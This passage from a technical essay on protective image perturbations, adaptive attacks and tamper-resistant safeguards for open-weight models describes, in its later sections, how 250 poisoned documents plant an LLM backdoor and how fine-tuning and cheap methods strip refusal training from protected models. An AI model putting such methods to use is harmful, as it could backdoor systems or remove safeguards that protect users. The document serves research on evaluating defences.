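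The tester should also assume that the adversary knows the design, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. This is realistic for a public cloak. The adversary may lack the original pictures and any secret random values, but he should know how the program draws those values. *FeatMark* (2026), which introduces a watermark against style mimicry, includes such a test. The watermark is a small feature in the picture, chosen from a bank of candidates. One test adversary works out which candidate is present, locates it and edits it out, leaving the rest of the picture alone. Another ignores the feature and has a diffusion model redraw the picture.

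*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for people who test classifiers, warns that even the best attacks may do badly at their default settings, because people tuned them against older defences. The tester has to work out why a defence works and attack that part. One of the thirteen defences took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm. These operations cancel out mathematically, but computing them makes the gradients unstable, and removing them broke the defence. For cloaks, the weak part might be a signal near the picture's edges, as with VINE, or noise that every picture in a category shares, as with BAIT.

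Testers can easily give the adversary the wrong goal. A forger wants convincing imitations and may not care about recovering the original pixels, so a score for pixel accuracy would underrate an editor like GPT-4o, which redraws images freely. Someone training a classifier cares even less about how the pictures look, so BAIT should not have discounted its result under heavy JPEG compression.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients, and each has a rough counterpart for cloaks. The left column of the table shows what should happen in a sound test of a classifier.

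| Test of a classifier | Test of a cloak |
|---|---|
| With no limit on the changes, the adversary always succeeds | With the clean originals, the forger gets good imitations |
| A larger perturbation budget raises his success | More clean pictures in his collection raise his success |
| Many small steps work better than one large step | A tuned removal method works at least as well as its default settings |
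| Full access works better than perturbations from another model | A forger who can run the tool does at least as well as one who can't |
| Random changes don't succeed where the gradient search fails | Blurring or cropping doesn't succeed where elaborate removal fails |

A failed check usually means that the test adversary is too weak. The first row would have given reason to doubt the training script in the original Glaze tests, which made poor imitations even of unprotected art. VINE fails the last row, because cropping a sliver off each picture did far more damage to the watermark than any image editor did. Adding more noise removes more of a cloak but also more of the picture, so the forger in the test has to be free to choose the amount. Passing the checks also proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*,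 object that researchers had begun to treat Athalye's five signs as a sufficient test, although some defences mask gradients without showing those signs.

The tester should then vary everything the adversary could vary, including the generator, the fine-tuning script, the order of the cleaning steps and whether the model is pretrained. Several of the failures described earlier came from changing just one of these. People should judge the results wherever a score might mislead. The genre classifier, for example, labelled a ruined cubist painting as cubist. The tester should also give these judges control questions to catch careless answers.

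Cloaks require two further tests because a protector cannot recall a picture she has released, just as a developer cannot recall published model weights. The first is to compute the cloak using only models from before a cut-off date and try it on models released afterwards, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did with perturbations from 2015. A tool's makers could also keep a fixed archive of cloaked pictures and repeat the test whenever a major new model appears. The second is to give the adversary a realistic collection, in which some pictures carry an older cloak and some carry none. Fawkes 1.0 appeared to protect perfectly against its own surrogate model until half of the photos carried the previous version's cloak.

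### The best of several methods

Suppose a tester tries four ways of removing a cloak, and each succeeds on 40% of pictures. A forger can try all four on every picture. If the methods succeed independently, all four fail on only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 13% of pictures, so the forger succeeds on 87%. A tester who averaged the four success rates would wrongly conclude that the cloak protects 60% of pictures.

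Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each picture by the attack that works best on it. Let P(x, m) be 1 if picture x stays protected against method m and 0 if it doesn't. Then

average over x of [ min over m of P(x, m) ] ≤ min over m of [ average over x of P(x, m) ]

Here the left side is 13% and the right side is 60%. Many papers report the result for the single most successful method, which is the right side.

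Real methods are rarely independent. If all four succeed on exactly the same pictures, a forger who tries them all still succeeds on only 40%. If they overlap as little as possible, they can cover every picture, because four times 40% is more than 100%. More realistically, some pictures are easier than others. Suppose each method succeeds on 70% of the easy half and 10% of the hard half, which still averages 40%. If the methods are independent within each half, the four together succeed on 99% of the easy pictures and 34% of the hard ones, or 67% overall. Noisy upscaling and DiffPure probably overlap like this, since both add noise and have a diffusion model remove it. Testers can't work out the combined figure from the separate averages, so they need to record which pictures each method succeeds on.

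The adversary also has to recognise which attempt worked. This is easier for a forger than for someone removing a watermark or training on unlearnable data. If the tester uses judges to pick the best attempt, different judges should score it, because otherwise votes that favoured it by chance inflate the result.

The gap between average and worst case can be large for classifiers too. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a testing framework by an independent researcher, measured a gap of 23.5 percentage points on leading CIFAR-10 models when the adversary could choose among several kinds of perturbation.

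### AI agents as testers

Designing a separate attack for every defence takes expert time, and Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could automate it. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that partly automates the work by searching through combinations of known attack components. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than the standard set of attacks, and on the others it did about as well or slightly better.

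*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can carry out the whole attack on a defence. It contains 51 defences from real research code and 24 from a self-study course, whose code is written to be easy to analyse. The agent has to get the classifier running, obtain a usable gradient from it, take a single step along that gradient to check that it helps, and then build a full attack with many steps. It succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original level.

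Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the real code in the first version of the study, completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. It therefore failed on most of them before reaching the attack itself. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Each attempt on a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so running an agent on all 75 would cost roughly $40 to $280. A few months later, Carlini and colleagues reported that several agents together broke 87% of the course defences and 37% of the real ones.

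Those agents are now well over a year old. In *Claudini* (2026), newer agents started from a library of more than 30 existing attacks on language models and, with no person involved, developed algorithms that outperformed all of them. Designers have also begun to use language models to test their own defences. *APEX* (2026), which presents a protection for AI agents, used one to generate a separate set of attacks for each defence it compared, with feedback from the defended system.

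Face cloaks and unlearnable data would suit this kind of testing, because software can measure whether the adversary has succeeded. An agent could try hundreds of combinations of cleaning and training overnight. Style cloaks still need human judges at the end, though an agent could narrow down the candidates first. Agents can also help design defences. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents developed training methods against ten measurable faults in language models, such as deception, and the best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers.

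Easy testing should at least stop designers from releasing cloaks that known methods can defeat. But it helps the adversary more in the long run, because he can run a better agent on the same files three years later.

### Unlimited attackers and guarantees

A designer might object that no defence could pass such a test. If the adversary knows everything, computes for as long as he likes and is judged by his best attempt, a defence's failure may reveal little about how well it would work against the people an artist actually faces. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines whether classifier defences that fail against an adversary with full access might still work against a weaker one. It measures how well nine defences hold up as an adversary without full access grows stronger.

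But some defences do pass. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for adversarial training, and their attacks still left 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly classified. They judged every defence by its own stated rules, so the adversary had to stay within the perturbation budget that the designers chose.

A single worst-case figure leaves out useful information, as the objection says, so evaluations should report results for several adversaries. Hönig and colleagues did this by scoring naive mimicry and each countermeasure separately. An artist can then decide which adversaries worry her, though a method that takes an expert today may be free for anyone to download next year.

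Certified defences avoid the problem of untested attacks by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the classifier's answer. Randomised smoothing, the best-known method, classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label comes up with probability p, then no change smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, the limit is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a size of 1.74, so the guarantee covers less than a fifth of the usual perturbation budget.

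A proof also covers only the kind of change it describes. The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* notes that the Shadow Attack specifically targets certified defences, which people sometimes assume are safe from adaptive attacks. The software that checks such proofs can be wrong too, and Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established programs.

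Guarantees of this kind help the adversary when the protection is a cloak. A face recogniser with a certificate for changes as large as the cloak's would give the same answer for the cloaked photo as for the original, however the cloak was designed. A guarantee for the protector would have to cover every model and training method anyone might use on her pictures, including those that don't exist yet, and nobody knows how to describe that set. The certificate for unlearnable data mentioned earlier covers far less.

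## When acting first works and what imperfect protection is worth

A cloak that fails against an expert may still stop the adversaries an artist is likely to face. Cloak makers and their critics disagree about whether that justifies releasing one.

### The dispute over release

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that face cloaks can leave some people worse off than no tool at all, because people who would never have posted photos of themselves may do so if they trust the cloak. Hönig and colleagues make the same argument about artists. They add that cloaks degrade the published picture, which is a drawback even for artists who understand the risk.

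The Glaze team replied that antivirus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are also useful without lasting guarantees. It argued that artists suffer harm every day, and that most of them understand that protecting their work is an ongoing battle. Hönig and colleagues warned that insecure tools may mislead artists, and called for other kinds of protection. They did not argue that nobody should release a tool that might be broken one day, though the team attributes that view to its critics.

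The comparison with firewalls only partly fits, because updating a firewall protects everything still behind it, while updating a cloaking tool does nothing for cloaked pictures that somebody has already copied.

A small calculation shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose 100 artists use a cloak, and 30 of them would have kept their work offline without it. Suppose also that one published portfolio in ten attracts a forger. Without the tool, 70 artists publish and forgers copy 7 of them. With the tool, all 100 publish and 10 attract a forger. If the cloak stops half of the forgers, they copy 5 artists, but if it stops only a fifth, they copy 8. In general, let s be the share of users who would otherwise have withheld their work, and e the share of forgers the cloak stops. The tool reduces copying if

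1 − e < 1 − s, or e > s

This leaves out the commissions the 30 artists gain by publishing. An artist who knows the odds may reasonably accept more copying in return for more customers, but the critics' objection is about artists who don't know them.

Nobody seems to have counted how many forgers try to defeat a cloak. If nine in ten run a standard script without trying, and the cloak stops 70% of those and none of the others, e is 63%. That figure will fall as removal methods get easier to use, so a cloak can reduce copying at first and increase it later.

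For faces, e can fall much faster. Many customers may use the same company's recognition model, so the company only has to retrain it once to defeat a cloak for all of them. The harm also lasts longer, because a face changes slowly. Artists' styles change more: in the survey by Shan and colleagues, more than 81% of artists said their style had changed over their career, and half of these were less concerned about theft of their old styles. So even a few years of protection could matter to an artist. Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI 'Poison' into Their Art. Here's How It Works* describes an illustrator, Mignon Zakuga, who within a year lost several would-be clients from her waiting list to AI-generated images, often in a style like hers. The argument about false security is therefore much stronger against face cloaks than against style cloaks.

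### What artists do and understand

Neither side measured whether people publish more because they have a cloak, but surveys give some indirect evidence. Over 95% of the artists Shan and colleagues surveyed posted work online. Of these, 53% expected to reduce or remove it because of AI mimicry, or had already done so, and 55% of that group thought posting less would significantly affect their careers. If a cloak persuaded the whole group to keep publishing, s would be about 53%, and the cloak would have to stop more than half of forgers to reduce copying. The real value of s is probably lower, since an artist who takes down some pictures usually leaves others up.

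*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) later surveyed 203 artists as part of a study of how websites and artists respond to AI crawlers, the programs that collect online data for AI companies. Of these, 83% had taken some action against AI, and 71% of that group used Glaze. Other common steps were posting less, posting at lower resolution and moving to platforms with better protection. The figures don't show how many Glaze users also took these steps. The share of Glaze users may also be unusually high, because the researchers recruited through artists' networks and some of the researchers were from the University of Chicago.

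The same survey suggests that artists will knowingly use imperfect measures. It included questions about robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask crawlers to stay away. Most of the artists had never heard of it, and 77% of those who hadn't doubted that AI companies would respect it. Even so, 47% of all the artists were interested in using it or already did.

Glaze's makers have warned users about its limits on their website, on social media and in emails. But their explanation of Glaze is less consistent. They list cropping, compression, added noise and other simple changes, and write that "None of those things break Glaze". Further down, they describe the noisy upscaling attack and its significant results against version 1.1. Noise alone may not defeat the cloak, but an artist who stops reading after the first passage could easily overestimate the protection.

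### What removal costs

A cloak can also be useful if it makes copying too expensive. Suppose a remover costs F to build, the adversary uses it on N pictures, and processing each one costs r. Then

cost per picture = F ÷ N + r

The cloak deters an attacker if removing it costs more than the picture is worth to him. A remover that costs $10,000 to build adds $500 per picture for someone who wants 20 pictures, but only one cent for someone who wants a million. At that scale, deterrence depends mostly on the running cost and the value of each picture.

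Noisy upscaling takes up to four minutes per picture on a workstation graphics card. If the card costs 60 cents an hour, that is up to four cents per picture. A trained remover like LightShed needs only one pass through a network. If that pass takes a hundredth of a second, a million pictures cost about $2 to process. The table shows the total cost under these assumptions.

| Method | 20 pictures | 1 million pictures | 600 million pictures |
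|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy upscaling, with free software | $0.80 | $40,000 | $24 million |
| Trained remover, $10,000 to build | $10,000 | $10,002 | $11,000 |

For the largest collection, noisy upscaling would cost 40 times as much as training the first version of Stable Diffusion, so a mass scraper would build a remover instead. A forger would use the free software, and if anyone publishes a trained remover, he can use that for free too. His main obstacles are finding out about a method and getting it to work, which probably puts off many hobbyists until somebody turns it into a simple app.

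The two adversaries also value pictures differently, so raising costs deters the forger less than the mass scraper. A scraper has millions of other pictures to choose from, so an extra few cents might be enough to make him skip a cloaked one. A forger who wants one illustrator's style has no substitute for her work, and a single commission could pay for the processing many times over.

### Nightshade as a deterrent

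Nightshade at least targets model developers, the adversaries more likely to be deterred by costs. Shan and colleagues argue that a poisoned model is expensive to repair because methods for making a model forget particular data do not work well at this scale. The developer may have to go back to an older version. In the team's tests, 250 attacks, each on a different prompt, left one version of Stable Diffusion unable to generate meaningful images.

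But the threat need not cost a trainer more than the cheapest way of dealing with it:

added cost = the smaller of (cost of filtering) and (chance of damage × cost of repair)

Suppose a trainer with 600 million pictures has a 5% chance of having to repeat a $600,000 training run, an expected loss of $30,000. By the estimate above, a remover would cost $11,000, so the trainer would build one if it worked reliably. Licensing the pictures would cost $60 million even at ten cents each. A more expensive training run would raise the expected loss but not the cost of filtering. Nightshade could still lead a trainer to leave out pictures that are hard to clean, but it is unlikely to make licensing the cheaper option.

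There appears to be no documented case of Nightshade damaging a model that a company had deployed. Shan and colleagues tested it on models they had trained or updated themselves. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that the tool has no effect, because a company that noticed damage before release could quietly go back to an earlier version. But a deterrent depends on trainers believing in the threat, and a publicly visible model failure would have done more to convince them than download numbers.

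### Why encryption can survive moving first

Someone who sends an encrypted message also commits first. An adversary can copy it, keep it for decades and know exactly how the encryption method works, but he doesn't have the key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Each extra bit doubles this work and adds almost none for the sender.

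A protector has no comparable way to strengthen a cloak. A larger perturbation damages her picture, and nothing suggests that it makes removal exponentially harder. Unlike an encrypted file, which can be meaningless without the key, a cloaked drawing has to look right to every visitor, including the forger. The information he wants is therefore still in the picture, and a model that processes pictures more like people do can learn from it.

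Encryption still carries the risk of moving first. An adversary can record traffic now and decrypt it later if somebody finds a flaw in the method. A large enough quantum computer could also break the public-key methods that many systems have used to agree on keys. Switching to a newer method protects future messages but not those already recorded. The sender makes the same kind of bet as the illustrator, but with much better odds, because the leading methods have withstood decades of public attempts to break them.

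### Poison that the trainer does not know about

Hidden poisoning of training data can succeed without such a large computational gap, because the trainer may not know to look for it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much poison this takes.

The poisoned documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Each document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A model with the backdoor should write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish.

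The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and repeated each setup three times. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work reliably in any model. With 250, it worked at every size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

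Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Nightshade, by contrast, needed more poisoned pictures as the number of clean pictures of the same subject grew. This is probably because the model keeps learning what dogs look like from clean pictures of dogs, while ordinary documents don't contain the secret trigger, so nothing in them contradicts the backdoor.

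Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so their study does not show that 250 documents can compromise a finished commercial product. In another experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German slowly weakened as training on clean data continued. In its own account of the study, Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

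The same account calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the poisoner commits first and the trainer can then inspect both the data and the model. The poisoner therefore has an advantage only if the trainer doesn't inspect them or doesn't know what to look for. Makers of a public cloaking tool can't count on this, because anyone can run the tool and train a detector on its output. A poisoner doesn't have to release a tool, and can keep the trigger secret.

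The poisoner's task is also easier because one compromised model may be enough, and if that model is available to the public, the poisoner can check that the backdoor works by typing in the trigger. An illustrator's cloak has to work on every model that anyone trains on her picture, and she rarely finds out whether it worked.

### Law, access limits and withholding

Both sides of the dispute want protection that doesn't depend on perturbations. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues see laws restricting facial recognition as users' only hope. Hönig and colleagues call for better non-technical protections, and the Glaze team describes its tool as a way to help artists until legal and regulatory efforts take hold.

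Unlike a cloak, the law can still change after an adversary has copied the files. A new law could forbid a company from using photos it collected years ago, however they were cloaked. But someone has to discover and prove the use, and Shan and colleagues note that legal action can take years and is difficult to enforce internationally. Legal action is likely to work better against a company with offices and customers than against an anonymous forger.

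Access limits are meant to prevent copying. According to UC San Diego's *How can visual artists protect their work from AI crawlers*, keeping work away from crawlers is one of the best protections, but most artists lack the tools or the knowledge to do it. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* examined over 1,100 artists' websites and found that most used hosting services that did not let the artists edit robots.txt. Of the artists who could edit it, fewer than 17% asked AI crawlers to stay away.

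The file does have some effect. In the researchers' tests, Bytespider was the only major training-data crawler that ignored it, although most crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants also ignored it. Licensing can also change a website's policy. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular sites dropped their restrictions on OpenAI's crawler, and many of them belonged to publishers that had signed data deals with the company. A single illustrator has little of the bargaining power that lets large publishers negotiate over access.

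A platform can help artists who don't know about these settings by choosing a protective default. ArtStation's new owners are doing this for AI training (Plunkett, 2026, *ArtStation Has New Owners*). The Human Consent Registry, which the actor Cate Blanchett's non-profit launched in June 2026, applies a similar idea to people's likenesses. People in the United States and the European Union can use it to record how AI systems may use their identity (Dellinger, 2026, *Cate Blanchett Launches 'Human Consent Registry' to Help Protect Your Likeness*). Such requests work only if the other side cooperates, and the man who scraped Cara ignored its tags.

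Withholding a picture leaves the adversary nothing to process, and no later model can change that. But artists who live on commissions need to show their work, so many compromise. More than 80% of the artists in Shan and colleagues' survey had already added watermarks or posted smaller versions of their pictures. Reducing a picture's resolution permanently removes fine detail, since an upscaler can only guess what was there, but it may not protect the artist's style. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on pictures 512 pixels a side, so a picture too small to print well can still be large enough for a forger to train on.

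## Safeguards in model weights and outputs that cannot be recalled

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, just as an illustrator cannot recall a drawing posted online. Anyone can copy the files, and releasing a safer version a month later will not change the copies people already have. Unlike a forger, who chooses which model to train on a fixed set of pictures, someone who downloads a language model starts with a fixed model and chooses the training data.

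Developers usually train language models to refuse harmful requests. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) cites earlier studies which found that a few steps of fine-tuning are enough to remove this training from published weights. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also filter requests and monitor users, but these measures do not apply when other people download the weights and run the model themselves. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards in the weights that survive further training, a property called tamper resistance.

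### Training against a simulated adversary

One approach is to simulate the attack before releasing the model. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) proposed this, and *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applies it to large language models with a method called TAR. TAR repeats four steps.

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy briefly on harmful material, using one of several simulated attacks.
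2. Measure how harmful the copy has become.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would have produced a less harmful copy.
4. Adjust it to preserve its performance on ordinary text as well, then discard the copy.

In symbols, with θ for the weights, a(θ) for the weights after attack a, H for harmfulness and R for the loss of ordinary performance, TAR solves

minimise over θ: average over simulated attacks a of H(a(θ)) + λ × R(θ)

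The number λ sets how much ordinary performance counts. Anti-DreamBooth simulates the adversary's fine-tuning in much the same way, and both methods depend on how well the simulation matches the adversary's actual fine-tuning. The simulations are usually short. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained their own version of TAR using simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps each.

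SEAM, a method from 2025, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. It uses two gradients, which show how the model's error on harmful text and on ordinary text would change with each weight. Training pushes the gradients towards opposite directions (a similarity of −1), so that a small step that makes the model better at harmful text makes it worse at ordinary text. An adversary should therefore end up with a useless model. This trade-off is only certain for small steps from the published weights, because both gradients change as the weights change.

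The TAR paper describes its method as the first to hold up under the tests it considered. It reports that TAR withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, and it tests the method against 28 adversaries, most of which were the same attack with different settings. Two used a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer resources, and they largely defeated the safeguard, but they had little effect on the average over all 28 reported in the main results table.

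### What happened when others repeated the tests

Qi and colleagues retested TAR and RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful questions towards random noise. They used the published models and only the kinds of attack that the designers had said their methods could withstand.

The RepNoise team's code always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues' first change was to shuffle the examples. They then ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates they tried, the most harmful of the five resulting models was almost as harmful as one that had never had the safeguard.

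TAR's evaluation used a multiple-choice biology test as a proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons. The protected model scored 25%, the same as random guessing. The TAR paper reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each scored over 60%, close to the original model's score.

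An adversary can run an attack several times and keep the best result, just as a forger can try several methods of removing a protective perturbation. If an attack works one time in three, five independent runs have an 87% chance of at least one success.

Other small changes also mattered. A widely used training program broke both safeguards more reliably than the designers' own code. Putting the test questions in the model's standard chat format raised the score of the first published TAR model from 25% to over 45%, before any fine-tuning. The designers independently released a second version without this problem, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the model without TAR.

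Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers, and the TAR model recovered much of its score after training on material its designers had chosen for it to retain. Neither dataset could have taught the models what they had supposedly forgotten, so the knowledge had probably never been removed.

Kuo and colleagues bypassed refusals without fine-tuning. They tried two well-known methods that need few resources on an 8-billion-weight Llama model protected with SEAM or with the version of TAR meant to preserve refusals. On one set of harmful requests, the more effective method raised the share that the SEAM model answered from 2% to 73%, and the share that the TAR model answered from 5% to 26%. On another set, the shares rose from 0% to 96% for SEAM and from 4% to 62% for TAR. TAR held up better, but its training rehearsed only fine-tuning attacks.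 *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that testing against fine-tuning alone gives an incomplete picture of tamper resistance. Kuo and colleagues also built a countermeasure that lowered success rates by 10% to 20%, but it can help only models that developers have not yet released.

The broadest test so far is *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 21 open models and nine kinds of tampering. For each combination, the software tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. This limit was needed because a model that complies with every request is of little use if it has lost its knowledge. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack, including five with published defences.

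Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves. Four of the defences made almost no difference to two of the models. TAR lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The model that TAR's designers published did better. Its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 below the undefended model's, but even before any tampering it scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test instead of 0.45.

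These defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. A tuned version of one of them, Booster, cut harmfulness on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help a business avoid accidentally removing the safeguards when it fine-tunes a model on its own documents. Qi and colleagues suggest making limited claims of this kind, and compare them to a safe's rating, which certifies that the safe can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

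The developer must release a safeguard before the adversary attacks it, and the adversary can see every weight and usually the published method. But most of these failures came from known techniques that the designers could have tried before release, so they are stronger evidence of weaknesses in present methods than of a disadvantage in moving first. A safeguard that leaves the knowledge in the weights has the same problem as a cloak that must leave the drawing visible.

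### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, again measuring the effect with weapons-related biology questions. The filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. In the two-stage version, a small classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to drop. The strictest version dropped all of them, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

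The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general tests. On biology questions with the answer options hidden, they scored no better than chance. Hiding the options matters because models can often guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. On this test, picking the longest option scores 46%.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models withstood this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid those added safeguards, but it did not supply the knowledge that filtering had kept out of the models.

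Resistance can seem greater than it is when it is measured in steps. The 300 million tokens are about 0.06% of the 550 billion the model trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in rented computing time. This assumes that the adversary has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a model, which is not true of every adversary.

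Maiwald and colleagues removed virus proteins from the training data of protein sequence models. Filtering hurt the larger models more, as a developer would want, and cost more to undo in them. But even for the largest model, with 3 billion weights, fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for $47 to $79 on the measure that cost the most to restore.

An adversary may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding a second safeguard after training prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an adversary who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. This weakness is less serious than it looks, because anyone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model's help.

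More recently, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) questions what the fine-tuning tests measure, because two models can give identical answers to everything and still learn at different speeds. The researchers changed the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models in a way that took little compute and affected how the models learn but not their outputs. The table shows accuracy after 293 training updates, averaged over three runs.

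| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The change closed the gap on the training questions and more than half of the gap on new ones. Applied in the other direction, it made a model trained on all the dangerous material look about as resistant as one that was not. This resembles the hidden gradients of earlier classifier defences.

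Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once testers allow for such changes, but their results don't support a claim that strong. Six points of the gap on new questions remained, and 293 updates is a very short attack compared with 10,000 steps. Their case against treating missing information as a guarantee is stronger. For example, suppose the right answer is always x, and a developer releases a model that outputs a × x with a = 0. The output is always zero and reveals nothing about the answer, but a single training step can set a to 1.

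Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter out documents on a subject and also use them to make the model worse at that subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step that raises the model's error on some of the removed documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and counted how many tokens of medical papers a model had to train on before it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

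| Method | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after training | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

Retraining the larger model took about 20 times as many tokens after suppression as after filtering alone, and suppression caused little loss of general ability. The advantage grew with model size. Still, the 2.09 million tokens needed were only about 0.01% of what the model had trained on. The token count may understate the benefit, because the suppressed model was still behind the filtered one on medical exam questions when the longest attack ended. The test would be worth repeating after a change like the one Rosati and colleagues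 made, since suppression might also work partly by slowing the model's learning.

Filtering is the nearest thing to keeping a picture offline. The adversary sees all the weights but has to bring the missing knowledge himself, and how much protection that gives depends on how hard the knowledge is to find. A later, better filter does not reach models already released. Nor can any safeguard of this kind cost him more than his cheapest alternative:

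cost to the adversary = the smallest of (cost of retraining this model), (cost of using another open model) and (cost of training a new one)

A developer who uses the filter therefore gains little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model without it. Because the adversary moves after the developer, a determined one with the right data can always succeed eventually, but the gap between 0.10 and 2.09 million tokens suggests that better methods can considerably increase the number of tokens an attack needs.

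### Protection built into an image generator

*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, October 2026) combines both kinds of commitment, because an artist publishes a cloaked picture and a developer publishes a generator trained to respond to the cloak. The study retrained the encoder and part of the decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 so that pictures cloaked with Mist come out as a bold pattern while other pictures pass through normally. The cloak now only has to be recognisable to the model, rather than disrupt it, so a budget of 2/255 is enough.

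The adversary has the weights and the public cloaking tool, so he can cloak his own pictures and retrain the encoder to turn them back into the clean originals. After he does this once, the altered model ignores the cloak on every picture. Kang and colleagues simulated this attack during training, much as TAR does, and compared two versions.

In the short version, each simulated attack lasts only three to five updates. The real attacker's weights moved 20 to 50 times as far over ten epochs, or passes through his pictures. The long version therefore runs the simulated attack for a whole epoch and records the change in the weights, Δ. It then starts each short simulation from θ + Δ instead of θ, so that training prepares the model for an attack already under way. The software recomputes Δ every epoch because the model it is defending also changes.

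Kang and colleagues measured protection by editing a cloaked picture and its clean original in the same way and scoring how different the results looked. The original generator, which was not trained to respond to the cloak, scored 0.225, so they counted the protection as removed once the score fell to that level. They measured clean fidelity, in decibels, as how closely the results for uncloaked pictures matched the original generator's.

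| Training | Protection before the attack | After 20 epochs | Removed after | Clean fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 0.751 | 0.118 | 1 epoch | 30.9 dB |
| With short simulations | 0.764 | 0.107 | 1 epoch | 29.8 dB |
| With long simulations | 0.743 | 0.622 | more than 20 epochs | 25.7 dB |

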